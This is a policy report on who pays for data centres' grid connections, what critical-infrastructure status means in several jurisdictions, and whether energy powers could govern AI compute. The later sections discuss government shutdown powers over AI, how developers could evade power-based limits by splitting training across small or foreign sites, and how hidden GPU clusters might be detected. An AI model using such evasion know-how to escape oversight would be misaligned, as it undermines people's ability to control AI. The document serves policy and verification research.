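Pennsylvania uses permits instead of a tariff to make data centres pay. Under an executive order that Governor Josh Shapiro signed in August 2026, data centres above 25 MW get faster environmental review if they agree to certain standards. One standard requires them to pay all the costs they cause "in whole or in part", including network upgrades. Developers can refuse, but the state will not consider their applications until they have every local permit.

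### The cost recovery agreements FERC wants

State tariffs can divide costs only among a state's own retail customers, but PJM's transmission costs can also shift between utilities, and therefore between states. FERC describes its role as guarding against cost shifts among transmission customers, while the states guard against them among retail customers. If FERC makes a data centre's supplier pay for an upgrade, the state still decides whether the supplier recovers the money from the data centre or from households.

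In its June 2026 orders, FERC asked the grid operators to add a standard cost recovery agreement to their tariffs. The customer would have to contribute a minimum amount towards the transmission owner's costs, whether or not the data centre opened as planned, and post credit support, such as a bank guarantee. According to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026), security already posted under a retail agreement could count towards these obligations, so that the data centre does not pay for the same protection twice.

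The agreements could also address the years when a line is finished but the data centre is not yet at full power. Whether they do depends on how the operators structure them, according to *Commissioner Rosner's Remarks* (2026). FERC wants operators to publish the cost of each planned upgrade and the request that made it necessary, which would help state regulators check who is paying.

In March 2026 FERC approved five agreements of this kind between the Illinois utility ComEd and data-centre developers. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) describes the security in these agreements as significant, since it covers the expected cost of serving the site over an initial term that is often ten years.

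FERC suggested setting the minimum contribution by the number of megawatts a customer requests. In her statement on the orders, Commissioner Judy Chang warned that contributions "untethered" from the actual cost of serving a data centre may not protect other customers. In our example, at $100,000 per megawatt, the site pays $360 million over 12 years. If its upgrades cost $600 million, other customers would owe the remaining $240 million, even if the site opened on time and used all its power.

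In July, consumer advocates from five states made a related complaint that FERC's order to PJM did not address how to allocate the cost of network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). An agreement can guarantee that a data centre pays the standard transmission rate for years, but if PJM spreads the cost of the upgrade over everyone, that rate rises for everyone.

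A dispute in Wisconsin shows how hard these agreements are to write. American Transmission Company and an affiliated utility did not consult Microsoft when they negotiated terms for serving its data centres. Microsoft told FERC that the terms contained nothing to stop the utility's other customers from paying for its equipment, that Microsoft might have to pay twice, and that the fee for leaving early would give the transmission company a windfall. The transmission company and the utility say the agreements protect other customers and respond directly to FERC's concerns. The state regulator considered the agreements an improvement on past practice but "far from fully responsive" to FERC's order.

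### On-site power and the Energy Department's filing

A data centre with its own generators can reduce its share of grid costs by "netting", or subtracting its generation from its demand before the transmission charge applies. With 250 MW of generation on site, our 300 MW data centre would pay for 50 MW, and its annual charge would fall from $30 million to $5 million at the rate in the example.

That is a good deal for the data centre if it still expects the grid to supply all 300 MW when its generators fail. According to White & Case, FERC preliminarily found this kind of netting by large loads unjust and unreasonable and told operators to set a size limit for it. A data centre could still pay for only 50 MW by choosing PJM's firm contract demand service, but then it could not rely on the grid for more.

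The question of who pays applies to power stations as well as wires. PJM plans a "reliability backstop procurement", a special purchase of new generation to cover an expected shortage. In October 2026 the US Department of Energy intervened at FERC to support charging large users for it. The department's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) says that large loads should pay for the generation and infrastructure needed to serve them, and should be free to build, bring or buy their own capacity. FERC, which alone can approve this outcome, had already recommended that PJM revise its tariff to allocate these costs appropriately.

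The purchase also shows what a bad forecast could cost. PJM first aimed to buy 6,800 MW, but after utilities lowered their forecasts for large loads, it might need as little as 630 MW, according to Jefferies analysts cited in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). If PJM had signed long contracts for the original amount, someone could have had to pay for more than 6,000 MW of power stations that the newer forecasts suggested it might not need.

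AEP's figures had the same weakness. In September 2025 AEP (2025) gave PJM a projection for Ohio that included 85% of the demand requested by every data centre that had paid for a study. The total was 11.1 gigawatts, about twice what developers had signed for by February 2026.

### Deep and shallow charges in Europe

European regulators describe the same choice as one between "deep" and "shallow" connection charges. Under a deep charge, a new customer pays for its own link and for any reinforcement it makes necessary elsewhere on the network. Under a shallow charge, it pays only for the link, and all users pay for the reinforcement through their network charges. Many countries use something in between, such as charging the customer for a share of the nearest upgrades.

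National regulators in the EU approve connection charges, which must reflect costs, but EU law does not set a single rule for how much of the grid upgrades a new customer must pay for. A developer could face very different bills for identical sites on either side of a border. Germany lets network operators charge new customers a one-off contribution for each kilowatt they reserve. The contribution helps pay for the wider network and discourages customers from reserving more than they need.

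Great Britain has relatively shallow connection charges. A customer connecting to the transmission system pays for the equipment that only it uses, and general charges cover shared reinforcement. Since April 2023, most new customers on the local networks have not had to contribute to shared reinforcement either, unless their connection is exceptionally expensive. Ofgem approves both charging methods.

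Shallow charges make it cheaper to connect a factory or a heat network, but they also make it cheap to hold a place in the queue for a data centre that may never open. Ofgem's proposed commitment fee would partly offset this by protecting other customers if a data centre never opened, but not if it opened and used only a third of its capacity. AEP Ohio's minimum charge protects them in both cases.

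### Do data centres raise other people's bills?

A new customer can lower bills because much of a grid's cost is fixed. Suppose a region's grid costs $1 billion a year and serves 10,000 MW of demand, so customers pay $100,000 per megawatt. If our 300 MW site adds $10 million a year in new costs, the charge falls to about $98,000. If it adds $60 million, the charge rises to about $103,000. Other customers pay less whenever the site adds less than $30 million a year, which is what it would pay at the original charge.

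The best evidence that growth can lower prices comes from a comparison of US states between 2019 and 2024 by researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle. States where electricity demand grew faster tended to have smaller price increases. Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, which advises the state's legislature, found in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that data centres there were paying their full cost of service under existing rates. But it said the new power stations and lines they needed would probably raise costs for everyone.

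In PJM, by contrast, the market monitor calculated that existing and forecast data centres added about $9.3 billion to the cost of the 2025–26 capacity auction. Almost all customers contribute to capacity payments, which go to power stations for being available. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, found that utilities in seven PJM states passed on more than $4 billion in data-centre connection costs through general transmission rates for projects begun in 2024. Data centres also pay those rates, so this figure shows the costs spread over all customers rather than the net effect on bills.

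These findings are compatible. Between 2019 and 2024, many states had spare generation and lines, so a new customer mostly helped pay for existing equipment. PJM now has very little of either to spare, so each large data centre brings forward expensive construction and raises the price of capacity. In such a region, data centres probably do raise other customers' bills at present. Better terms for network upgrades would solve only part of the problem, because the capacity auction accounts for more of the increase than network costs do.

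Flexible demand from data centres could lower electricity rates. A 2026 study from Duke University's Nicholas Institute, cited by Utility Dive, found that cutting data centres' peak demand by 1% to 2% could reduce rates by 0.5% to 2.8%.

### How a price can stop a project

A utility that has to serve everyone can still set terms that many developers cannot meet. In Ohio, a developer has 45 days to pay for its study and 60 days to sign its contracts after receiving them. If it misses either deadline, its request counts as withdrawn and it goes to the back of the queue, even though nobody has refused it service.

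Collateral has a similar effect. AEP Ohio waives it for a customer with good credit ratings and cash worth more than ten times the required amount, which in our example would be over $1.5 billion. Google or Microsoft could easily meet this test. A small developer would have to raise $153 million or find a wealthy partner to co-sign the contract. The rule screens out speculators, but it also favours the largest technology companies over smaller competitors with serious projects.

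The timing of a deposit can matter as much as its size, because a developer often needs a firm grid connection before a bank will lend to it. A deposit that falls due too early can end a project that could have paid a few months later. ComEd and PowerHouse Hillwood disagreed over when a security deposit was due, and the dispute led to a lawsuit. During the dispute, ComEd asked FERC to cancel their transmission agreement and, according to the developer, cancelled a retail agreement that was awaiting approval by the Illinois regulator.

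Regulators cannot raise these charges without limit. US rates must be just and reasonable, and European charges must reflect costs. A regulator could fairly easily defend a $153 million guarantee for a site that needs a $360 million upgrade, but would struggle to defend it for a site that needs no upgrades.

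## What does critical-infrastructure status do for a data centre?

Critical-infrastructure status, the last of the seven powers over a large load, can bring a data centre protection, such as government help after a cyberattack. It can also impose duties on the operator, such as reporting incidents to a regulator, and give ministers power to direct the operator. A data centre may get one of these effects without the others.

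The effects depend heavily on who uses the computers. Some countries would regulate our 300 MW site closely even if an AI company owned it and used it only to train its own models. Others would regulate it only if the company rented computing to other businesses.

### Britain's designation of 2024

Britain first used critical-infrastructure status to protect data centres. In September 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, designated the country's data centres and cloud systems as critical national infrastructure, the same category as energy and water. He designated them as a class, so no official had to assess individual sites.

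The UK's designation of data centres as critical national infrastructure changed very little in law. It gave operators no new duties and ministers no new power over them. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, made the designation through a written statement, UK Parliament's *Designation of UK Data Infrastructure as Critical National Infrastructure* (2024), in which he promised closer contact between officials and the industry. The UK government added in a press release that it would be able to support the sector in critical incidents.

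The government acknowledged in its March 2026 factsheet on data centres that they still had no minimum requirements for cyber security or resilience, eighteen months after the designation. The factsheet gives the example of two data centres that served a National Health Service trust and failed during a heatwave in July 2022. Three hospitals lost most of their clinical computer systems, and the trust had £1.4 million in unplanned technology costs.

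### The duties in the British bill

The government introduced a bill in November 2025 to add the missing duties and powers. As introduced, UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would regulate data centres as essential services if they reach one of two thresholds:

- 1 MW for a data centre that serves other organisations
- 10 MW for an "enterprise" data centre, whose sole purpose is to provide computing for the business that owns or manages it

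Both thresholds measure the power available to the computing equipment, not the size of the grid connection. If our site used 1.3 times as much energy as its computers, about 230 MW of its 300 MW would count. That is above both thresholds, so the bill would cover the site whether the company trained its own models there or rented out the computers.

The communications regulator, Ofcom, would oversee data centres day to day. An operator would have to register with Ofcom, take proportionate steps to manage security risks, and report significant incidents, including some near misses. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that an operator would have 24 hours to send an initial notification and 72 hours for a fuller report. It would also have to tell customers likely to have been harmed. Ofcom could demand information, interview staff, enter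 the premises and impose fines.

A megawatt threshold is easy to apply but is a poor measure of importance. An AI company would lose time on a training run if our site failed, but doctors might have to cancel operations if a 0.8 MW data centre holding hospital records failed. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment in August 2026 that would let Ofcom regulate a data centre of any size if an incident there could significantly affect the economy or daily life (UK Parliament, *Running list of all amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026).

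The minister Kanishka Narayan had already answered a similar concern in committee. He described capacity as a proxy for importance and said the bill's rules on critical suppliers would cover some smaller data centres that serve essential services (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026).

The bill is close to becoming law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords are due to return to the bill on 7 December. Most of its duties will still need further regulations before they apply, according to Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*. The government will also have to decide who shares the regulator's role with Ofcom. The original text named the science and technology secretary, but *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that the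 new administration has disbanded the secretary's department.

A Lords committee concluded in November that the bill fell short of the security standards the country needs (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*).

### Could a British minister order a shutdown?

The bill would let the Secretary of State direct a regulated company to take or refrain from a particular action. According to the UK government's *Power to direct regulated entities*, an actual or threatened compromise of the company's network or information systems must pose a risk to national security, and the direction must be necessary and proportionate.

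The minister would normally have to consult the company first and put a copy of the direction before Parliament, but could skip either step for national security reasons. The company could ask a court to review the decision.

The government's example is a hostile state that has hidden inside a company's network. A minister could order the company to search for the intruder and remove it. If the intruder controlled our site's cooling system, an order to disconnect some of the computers would probably also meet the test. But an order to stop training a model because the model itself was dangerous would be much harder to justify, unless the danger involved a security or operational compromise.

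A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to £17 million or 10% of its turnover, whichever is higher, plus up to £100,000 a day if it continued. For a large AI company, 10% of turnover could mean billions. But the government intends to presume that only the regulated company's turnover counts. If a developer put the site in a special-purpose company, as Crusoe did in Texas, the maximum might be only £17 million. The regulations would have to set out when the rest of the corporate group's turnover also counts.

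The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an explicit power to shut down AI, with the support of 11 colleagues, including Conservatives and a member of Plaid Cymru. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) would allow regulations that let a minister shut down a data centre if an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise that posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have to install the equipment to carry out the order, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises.

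Sobel's text would still not have covered some AI training. It covers emergencies caused by AI systems that many people in the UK, or providers of essential services, can already use. A developer could therefore argue that an unreleased model was outside its scope, even if the developer had lost control of the model.

In September 2026, the UK government rejected a "kill switch" for dangerous AI models. It argued that blocking a model in Britain would do little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere, according to a BBC report carried in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is a good argument against relying on a British switch to stop a model that runs in several countries, but it is weaker when the only copy is in a British data centre.

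The government then proposed a different measure of its own for AI companies. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that an amendment of 19 October is meant to help officials understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment much more broadly, arguing that if a data centre or energy company used an AI model, the government could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier, inspect it and require it to test its models. She also objects that Parliament had very little time to examine the clause. Later regulations would set out the details, after consultation with industry.

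Ministers may also gain more control over equipment. MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026) describes government plans to order essential services to stop using technology from suppliers that pose a national security risk. This could affect which chips or power equipment a data centre may install.

### The EU's two directives

EU countries regulate the cyber security of data centres under the NIS2 Directive of 2022. It covers companies that provide a "data centre service" and are at least medium-sized, which generally means 50 employees or more than €10 million in both annual turnover and total assets. It has no megawatt threshold. The largest companies count as "essential entities" and face closer supervision and fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

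Under NIS2, national authorities can inspect an essential entity, order it to fix a weakness and, if it still fails to act, seek to temporarily ban its chief executive from managing the company. They use these powers to make the entity's service more secure, and have no general power under NIS2 to decide what its customers compute.

NIS2 excludes data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. An AI company that owned and operated our site to train its own models would therefore not be a data-centre provider under the directive, although it could come under NIS2 for other reasons, such as selling cloud services. If it instead leased the same building from a specialist operator, the operator would be covered.

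A second directive from 2022, on the resilience of critical entities (CER), deals with threats such as floods, sabotage and terrorism. Member states had until July 2026 to identify the companies whose failure would seriously disrupt an essential service. These can include digital-infrastructure companies, but most of the directive's duties do not apply to them. A data-centre operator therefore does not have to write a resilience plan or answer to supervisors under CER. The EU left these matters to NIS2, which also requires companies to protect their systems against physical threats. A member state can still support the operators it identifies or set stricter rules.

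Germany applied NIS2 through a law that took effect in December 2025. It kept an extra tier for "critical installations", which includes data centres that house other companies' equipment and have at least 3.5 MW of contracted capacity. Operators in this tier must have systems that detect attacks and must prove their compliance to the Federal Office for Information Security every three years. The interior ministry can also ban critical components from manufacturers it considers untrustworthy. The data-centre threshold does not apply to a company that houses only its own AI equipment.

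### The United States has no data-centre sector

The US government's National Security Memorandum 22, of April 2024, lists 16 critical-infrastructure sectors. Data centres do not have a separate sector and fall mainly under information technology, for which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the lead agency.

Belonging to a critical-infrastructure sector does little for a data centre by itself. CISA offers advice, shares warnings and runs exercises, but it has no general power to license a data centre or direct its work. Congress defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Many cloud data centres would meet this definition, but their owners cannot apply to CISA for a certificate giving their sites priority for electricity.

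The Federal Power Act uses a narrower term, "critical electric infrastructure", which section 215A defines as a system or asset of the bulk power system whose loss would harm national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Our site's computers are not part of that system, although the transmission line and substation that serve them may be. Even if that equipment meets the definition, that does not by itself make the customer critical.

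Under the same section, a data centre can get stronger protection if the Secretary of Energy designates it as critical to the country's defence and vulnerable to losing electricity from an outside supplier. The equipment that serves the data centre then becomes "defense critical electric infrastructure", if someone else owns it. Emergency orders can protect that equipment, and the data centre's owner must pay the extra cost.

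In May 2025, President Trump opened this route to AI with Executive Order 14299, which told the Secretary to start designating AI data centres at Department of Energy sites, or operating in coordination with them, as critical defence facilities where appropriate. Our site would have no obvious claim to that status if it stood on private land in Ohio and trained a commercial chatbot, but it would have a good one if the company moved the same computers to a national laboratory and trained models for nuclear weapons research. During an attack on the grid, the Secretary could use section 215A to keep electricity flowing to the laboratory while ordering a commercial site in Ohio to stop drawing power.

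### Australia's last-resort powers

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 gives the government more power to intervene inside a data centre than British or EU law does. Amendments in 2021 extended the Act to data storage and processing. It covers a commercial data centre that mainly stores or processes data for a government, or "business critical data" for the operator of another critical asset. Business critical data includes personal information about at least 20,000 people.

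The operator must register the asset, manage its risks and report cyber incidents, within 12 hours if the effect is significant. A site that only trained its owner's models would probably not meet the definition, because it would have no outside customer. But the home affairs minister can privately declare an asset critical if the country's security, defence, or social or economic stability depends on it, so the public might never learn that our site had this status.

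The government has three powers for a serious incident, and the conditions become stricter as the intervention becomes more direct.

| Power | What the government can do | Main extra condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information direction | Make the company explain what is happening | The information would help the government respond |
| Action direction | Order the company to do something, or not to do it | The company is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident itself |
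| Intervention request | Have the Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber intelligence agency, act on the company's systems | A cyber incident, and the agreement of the prime minister and the defence minister |

For all three, the incident must affect a critical asset and seriously threaten the country's stability, defence or security. The minister must also find that no existing regulatory system could deal with the incident effectively. An authorisation lasts up to 20 days.

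These powers covered only cyber incidents until 2024, when Parliament extended the first two to other hazards. The government could now issue directions after a fire or flood at a data centre, but the Signals Directorate can still step in only after a cyber incident. It can alter data or disconnect a computer from a network, which gives Australia a limited ability to stop some computing without cutting the electricity. The minister must be responding to an incident, however, and could not use the power just to slow the growth of AI.

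### China and Singapore

In China, the authorities responsible for each industry identify "critical information infrastructure" under regulations that took effect in September 2021. They consider how important a system is to the industry's core business, how much damage its failure would cause, and how the failure would affect other industries. They notify the operator, but China does not publish a full list. Operators must assess their risks every year and undergo a security review before buying network products that could affect national security.

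Singapore's parliament passed a Digital Infrastructure Bill in October 2026. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need a licence. The Infocomm Media Development Authority can fine companies up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore. It can also act against operators that fail to deliver the economic benefits they promised, which gives it power over the winners of Singapore's capacity competitions after their data centres open.

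### One AI site under seven sets of rules

The table assumes that the British bill passes with its original thresholds.

| Jurisdiction | Who decides | Site trains only its owner's models | Site rents computing space to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Parliament, through size thresholds | Covered | Covered |
| EU | EU and national law | Not covered as a data-centre provider | Covered if the operator is at least medium-sized |
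| Germany | Federal law and regulations | Not covered by the data-centre threshold | Covered, with the extra duties for critical installations |
| United States | Energy Secretary, for defence facilities | Only if critical to defence | Only if critical to defence |
| Australia | Legal definition, or the minister | Probably only if the minister declares it critical | Covered if it mainly handles qualifying data |
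| China | Authority for the industry | Depends on the authority's assessment | Depends on the authority's assessment |
| Singapore | Digital regulator, through licences | Depends on the licensing rules | Likely to need a licence |

Most of these laws are designed to protect services that people already rely on. A data centre that trains AI models can use as much electricity as a city without providing such a service. Once a hospital or bank depends on a finished model, the data centre that runs it has a much stronger claim to be critical than the one that trained it.

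Britain is the main exception because its bill sets thresholds in megawatts. This makes the bill more useful to a government that wants to know about large AI sites, although the thresholds were chosen with cyber security and outages in mind.

### Does the status keep the power on?

Critical-infrastructure status does not normally exempt a data centre from load shedding, because the rules on who loses power first are separate.

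Britain's 2024 designation of data centres as critical infrastructure did not protect them from rota disconnections, so an operator would still have to qualify under the electricity emergency code. In the EU, a data centre needs a place on the national list of high-priority grid users to get protection, and NIS2 does not provide one. In Australia, state officials decide which loads are too sensitive to cut, and a data centre's status under the infrastructure act does not determine their decision.

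American utilities and state regulators make similar choices. In Texas, an industrial customer can get critical-load status if losing power would create a dangerous or life-threatening condition on its premises. Losing weeks of AI training work in a blackout would not by itself meet this test. The federal defence designation comes closest to guaranteeing supply, but it protects supply only while a section 215A order is in force.

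China makes the clearest promise. Its 2021 regulations require the energy and telecoms industries to give special support to critical information infrastructure in other sectors. That should help a designated data centre when local officials decide whose power to cut, but the regulations do not set an order of priority or forbid cutting a designated site's power.

The duties can even make a data centre easier to disconnect. A regulator that requires a data centre to withstand a power failure will expect it to have generators and fuel. In a shortage, this gives the grid operator a good reason to disconnect it before a factory without backup power.

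### Does the status entrench AI sites or open them to oversight?

Critics can argue that designation ties the government to the industry, because a minister who has called data centres as important as water will find it awkward to refuse them land, electricity or help after an accident. Kyle's statement supports this concern, since it combined security with a promise to explore how to expand capacity. The law also treats interruption as the harm to prevent, so an official who wanted to pause a dangerous training run would have to use rules meant mainly to keep the computers running.

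Section 215A exempts sensitive information about critical electric infrastructure from US freedom-of-information law, and Australia can keep a declaration private. Both measures make attacks harder, but they also make it harder for residents and researchers to find out how a site affects people nearby.

The case for designation is that governments cannot supervise sites they know little about. Before the British bill, no regulator had a general right to enter a private data centre and check its resilience. Under the bill, Ofcom would have a list of operators, a contact at each one and the power to inspect. Officials who later wanted to oversee AI more closely could build on these arrangements, and the government appears to have already started doing so with the October amendment.

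Which argument is stronger depends on the benefits and obligations that come with the status. Britain's 2024 designation gave the industry recognition and imposed almost no obligations, so the critics had the better case. The bill would weaken that case, because it would add inspections and penalties without giving data centres priority for electricity. The American defence route is more likely to entrench AI sites, since it protects their power supply but gives the Department of Energy no new authority to inspect the models trained there.

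## Could these powers be used to govern AI compute?

Electricity interests people who want to govern AI because a large cluster of AI chips cannot run without power and is hard to hide while running. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME²D Model* (2025) calls regulated energy supply "a key lever for policymakers to influence AI development". Much of the research starts from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024), which argues that AI supercomputers are governable partly because they are easy to detect. Its example is a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which needs more than 25 MW, not counting cooling.

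Officials might use energy powers to speed up favoured AI sites, slow the build-out, track large clusters or shut down a site in a crisis. Each use would raise the same legal difficulty, because legislatures granted these powers for other purposes.

### What a court would ask

In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that FERC's predecessor could not ban racial discrimination in utilities' hiring, because the "public interest" in the Federal Power Act means plentiful electricity at fair prices, not the general welfare. The commission could, however, stop utilities from charging customers for the costs of illegal discrimination. By the same reasoning, FERC can address AI training's effects on the grid or electricity prices, but not the dangers of the finished model.

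FERC could not easily avoid this limit by giving a different reason. American courts can set aside an agency's decision if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend the agency to consider. In 2019 the Supreme Court also rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the explanation seemed contrived. A court would probably set aside a FERC rule limiting how fast data centres may change their demand if the agency's records showed that the real aim was to slow AI training.

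British courts apply a similar test. Under *Padfield v. Minister of Agriculture* (1968), a minister must use a power to promote the aims of the act that granted it. In the EU, a restriction must also be proportionate, which means it must be suitable for a legitimate aim, go no further than necessary, and not impose an excessive burden. A developer could argue that a direct rule on dangerous training would achieve more and harm fewer businesses than a cap on every data centre's electricity.

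Compensation is a smaller obstacle to a temporary measure than to a permanent one. In 2002 the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment. Courts instead weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the measure. A developer still waiting for a connection would have a weak claim, but the owner of a finished site worth billions would have a much stronger one if the government permanently shut it down. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires fair compensation when a government takes property, but lets governments regulate its use in the general interest.

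### How many megawatts does a training run need?

Developers and regulators often measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations. California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, gives chip figures that make it possible to convert this threshold into megawatts and days. For a 100 MW site with Nvidia's B200 chips, the calculation goes as follows:

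1. If the whole site uses 1.3 times as much energy as its computing equipment, about 77 MW reaches the servers.
2. A server with eight B200s needs up to 14.3 kW, so the site can run about 5,400 servers, or 43,000 chips.
3. Each server does the work of about 18 H100s, so the site matches about 97,000 H100s.
4. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that, the site performs about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.
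5. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations take 2.6 million seconds, or 30 days.

The table repeats the calculation for an older chip, for a more efficient liquid-cooled one, and for a 20 MW site.

| Nvidia chip | Chips at 100 MW | Days for 10²⁶ operations | Chips at 20 MW | Days for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 60,000 | 49 | 12,000 | 243 |
| B200 | 43,000 | 30 | 8,600 | 151 |
| GB200 | 51,000 | 25 | 10,000 | 126 |

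Breakdowns and other work on the same chips would lengthen these times. Less precise arithmetic, which Parshall assumes in his own estimates, could halve them.

Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure includes the later stages of training (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). On the B200 figures, a 20 MW site could therefore have trained most of these models in five months or less each. Such a site is too small for PJM's register, NERC's proposed standards, FERC's suggested definition of a large load or the Texas connection rules.

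Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss some capable models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. A 20 MW site with B200 GPUs could complete a 10²⁵-operation training run in 15 days.

Some developers use much more computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Our World in Data. That would take the 100 MW site more than nine months and the 20 MW site almost four years. Companies also need chips to run experiments and serve users, so large sites still matter even when the final training run could be done at a small one.

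Limiting a data centre's power slows a training run but does not prevent it. On B200s, a run of 10²⁶ operations uses about 72,500 MWh whether it takes one month or five. At €80 per MWh, that electricity would cost about €5.8 million, so even doubling the price would be unlikely to deter a leading AI company.

### Speeding up favoured sites

The British energy secretary has the best existing power to move a particular AI site up the grid connection queue. The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 lets ministers change the order of connections, but only to improve how the queue works. Publishing a list of strategic projects, with reasons for each choice, would help ministers show that they had used the power for this purpose.

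The US has no equivalent power to choose individual sites, but FERC can speed up the whole process. Energy Secretary Chris Wright gave "driving American AI innovation" as one reason for his October 2025 proposal, according to E&E News' *Regulators press FERC on state authority as Trump promotes data centers*. Neil Chatterjee, a former FERC chairman, told Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy that winning the AI race was the first of the country's three big energy challenges. This motive does not make FERC's June 2026 orders unlawful, because they apply to large loads of every kind and are based on problems with transmission service. An order that let AI sites connect before equally flexible factories would be much harder to defend.

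Wiseman and McHale (2026, *Harvard Environmental Law Review*) oppose top-down mandates. They support more transmission and clean generation, but deny that the country has an energy emergency like the one that justified federal direction during the Second World War.

Governments could also use faster grid connection as a bargaining tool. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes offering AI data centres quicker access to the grid in return for stronger security. This could work well because developers want the connection. But FERC would struggle to justify including protection against model theft in an electricity tariff. The Department of Energy could more easily impose such terms in leases for AI sites on its own land.

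The offer is worth little, whoever makes it, if the site must still wait years for a transformer. A developer might also lose interest in the security terms once the site has power, so the agreement would need penalties that still apply after connection.

### Slowing the build-out

British Columbia's Cabinet has the clearest power to slow AI data centre construction through the grid. A 2025 provincial act lets it cap or ban electricity supply to them, and it has already set a cap. An applicant could still challenge a ban meant to prevent dangerous AI, because the Conifex ruling requires Cabinet to respect the general aims of the Utilities Commission Act. A ban meant to protect the power supply would be legally safer.

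Elsewhere, regulators would find it easier to slow data centres where power is scarce than where it is plentiful. An EU regulator can give housing priority over data centres when the network is full, but it would have trouble refusing data centres a connection when there is spare capacity. American states can set stricter financial terms for data centres and use their authority over land, but utilities still have a duty to serve. These measures also affect data centres that have little to do with frontier AI, so they are poorly suited to a policy on dangerous AI training.

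Developers can get round the limits by building their own gas plants or dividing a training run between sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that AI companies used several data centres to train GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, and predicts that power shortages will encourage the practice. Each site trains a copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine their results. *PowerScale* (2026) proposes a way to pool electricity from many data centres for one run, since the spare power at any one site rises and falls.

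Five 20 MW sites could match the 100 MW site in the table, apart from the time lost in communication. Each would be below the usual American threshold, and PJM's register would not combine them if they were in different towns.

A company could also move abroad, as many did when Singapore paused data centre construction and neighbouring Malaysia had land and power available. A restriction in one country would then affect the location of computing more than the total amount. The effect on the total would be larger if several countries with most of the world's suitable sites acted together.

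Payments for cutting demand are too small to influence AI companies much. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) calls a few thousand dollars of such payments a "rounding error" beside the cost of delaying a frontier model. A compulsory limit would have more effect, but companies could still improve their algorithms. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress in AI to better algorithms and expects AI systems to speed up that research. Slower grid connections would therefore probably limit how many people can use AI and how many experiments companies can run, more than they would limit the best model's abilities.

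### Finding and tracking large clusters

US officials could start with the Energy Information Administration's power to survey major energy users. This power covers sites that never connect to the grid and, unlike NERC's authority, does not depend on a threat to reliability. The agency could ask how many AI chips a site has, since that helps explain the site's electricity use. The EU's data-centre database is another starting point, although most operators have not reported to it.

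Researchers studying how to verify an AI treaty want to use electricity data in two ways. The first is to find undeclared clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight sets of proposals and found power monitoring in five. It concluded that investigators can still find most facilities of about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, mainly by satellite, but that detection quickly becomes harder below this size. A 100 kW cluster is hard to pick out among millions of ordinary commercial customers. Even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice if its owner tries to hide it.

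Parshall is more optimistic about finding small clusters because he combines electricity records with inspections. With cooling, 16 H100s draw about 26 kW, as much as 20 American homes, and they run day and night. Most businesses use much less power when they are closed, so a cluster with its own meter would stand out. But a developer could hide the cluster inside a business that uses at least five times as much electricity.

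To complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in two years this way, the developer would need about 130 hidden clusters. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide one. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within the two years. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 13 clusters, so the same chance of finding one would take about 24,000 inspections a year. For comparison, US workplace-safety inspectors make roughly 30,000 visits a year.

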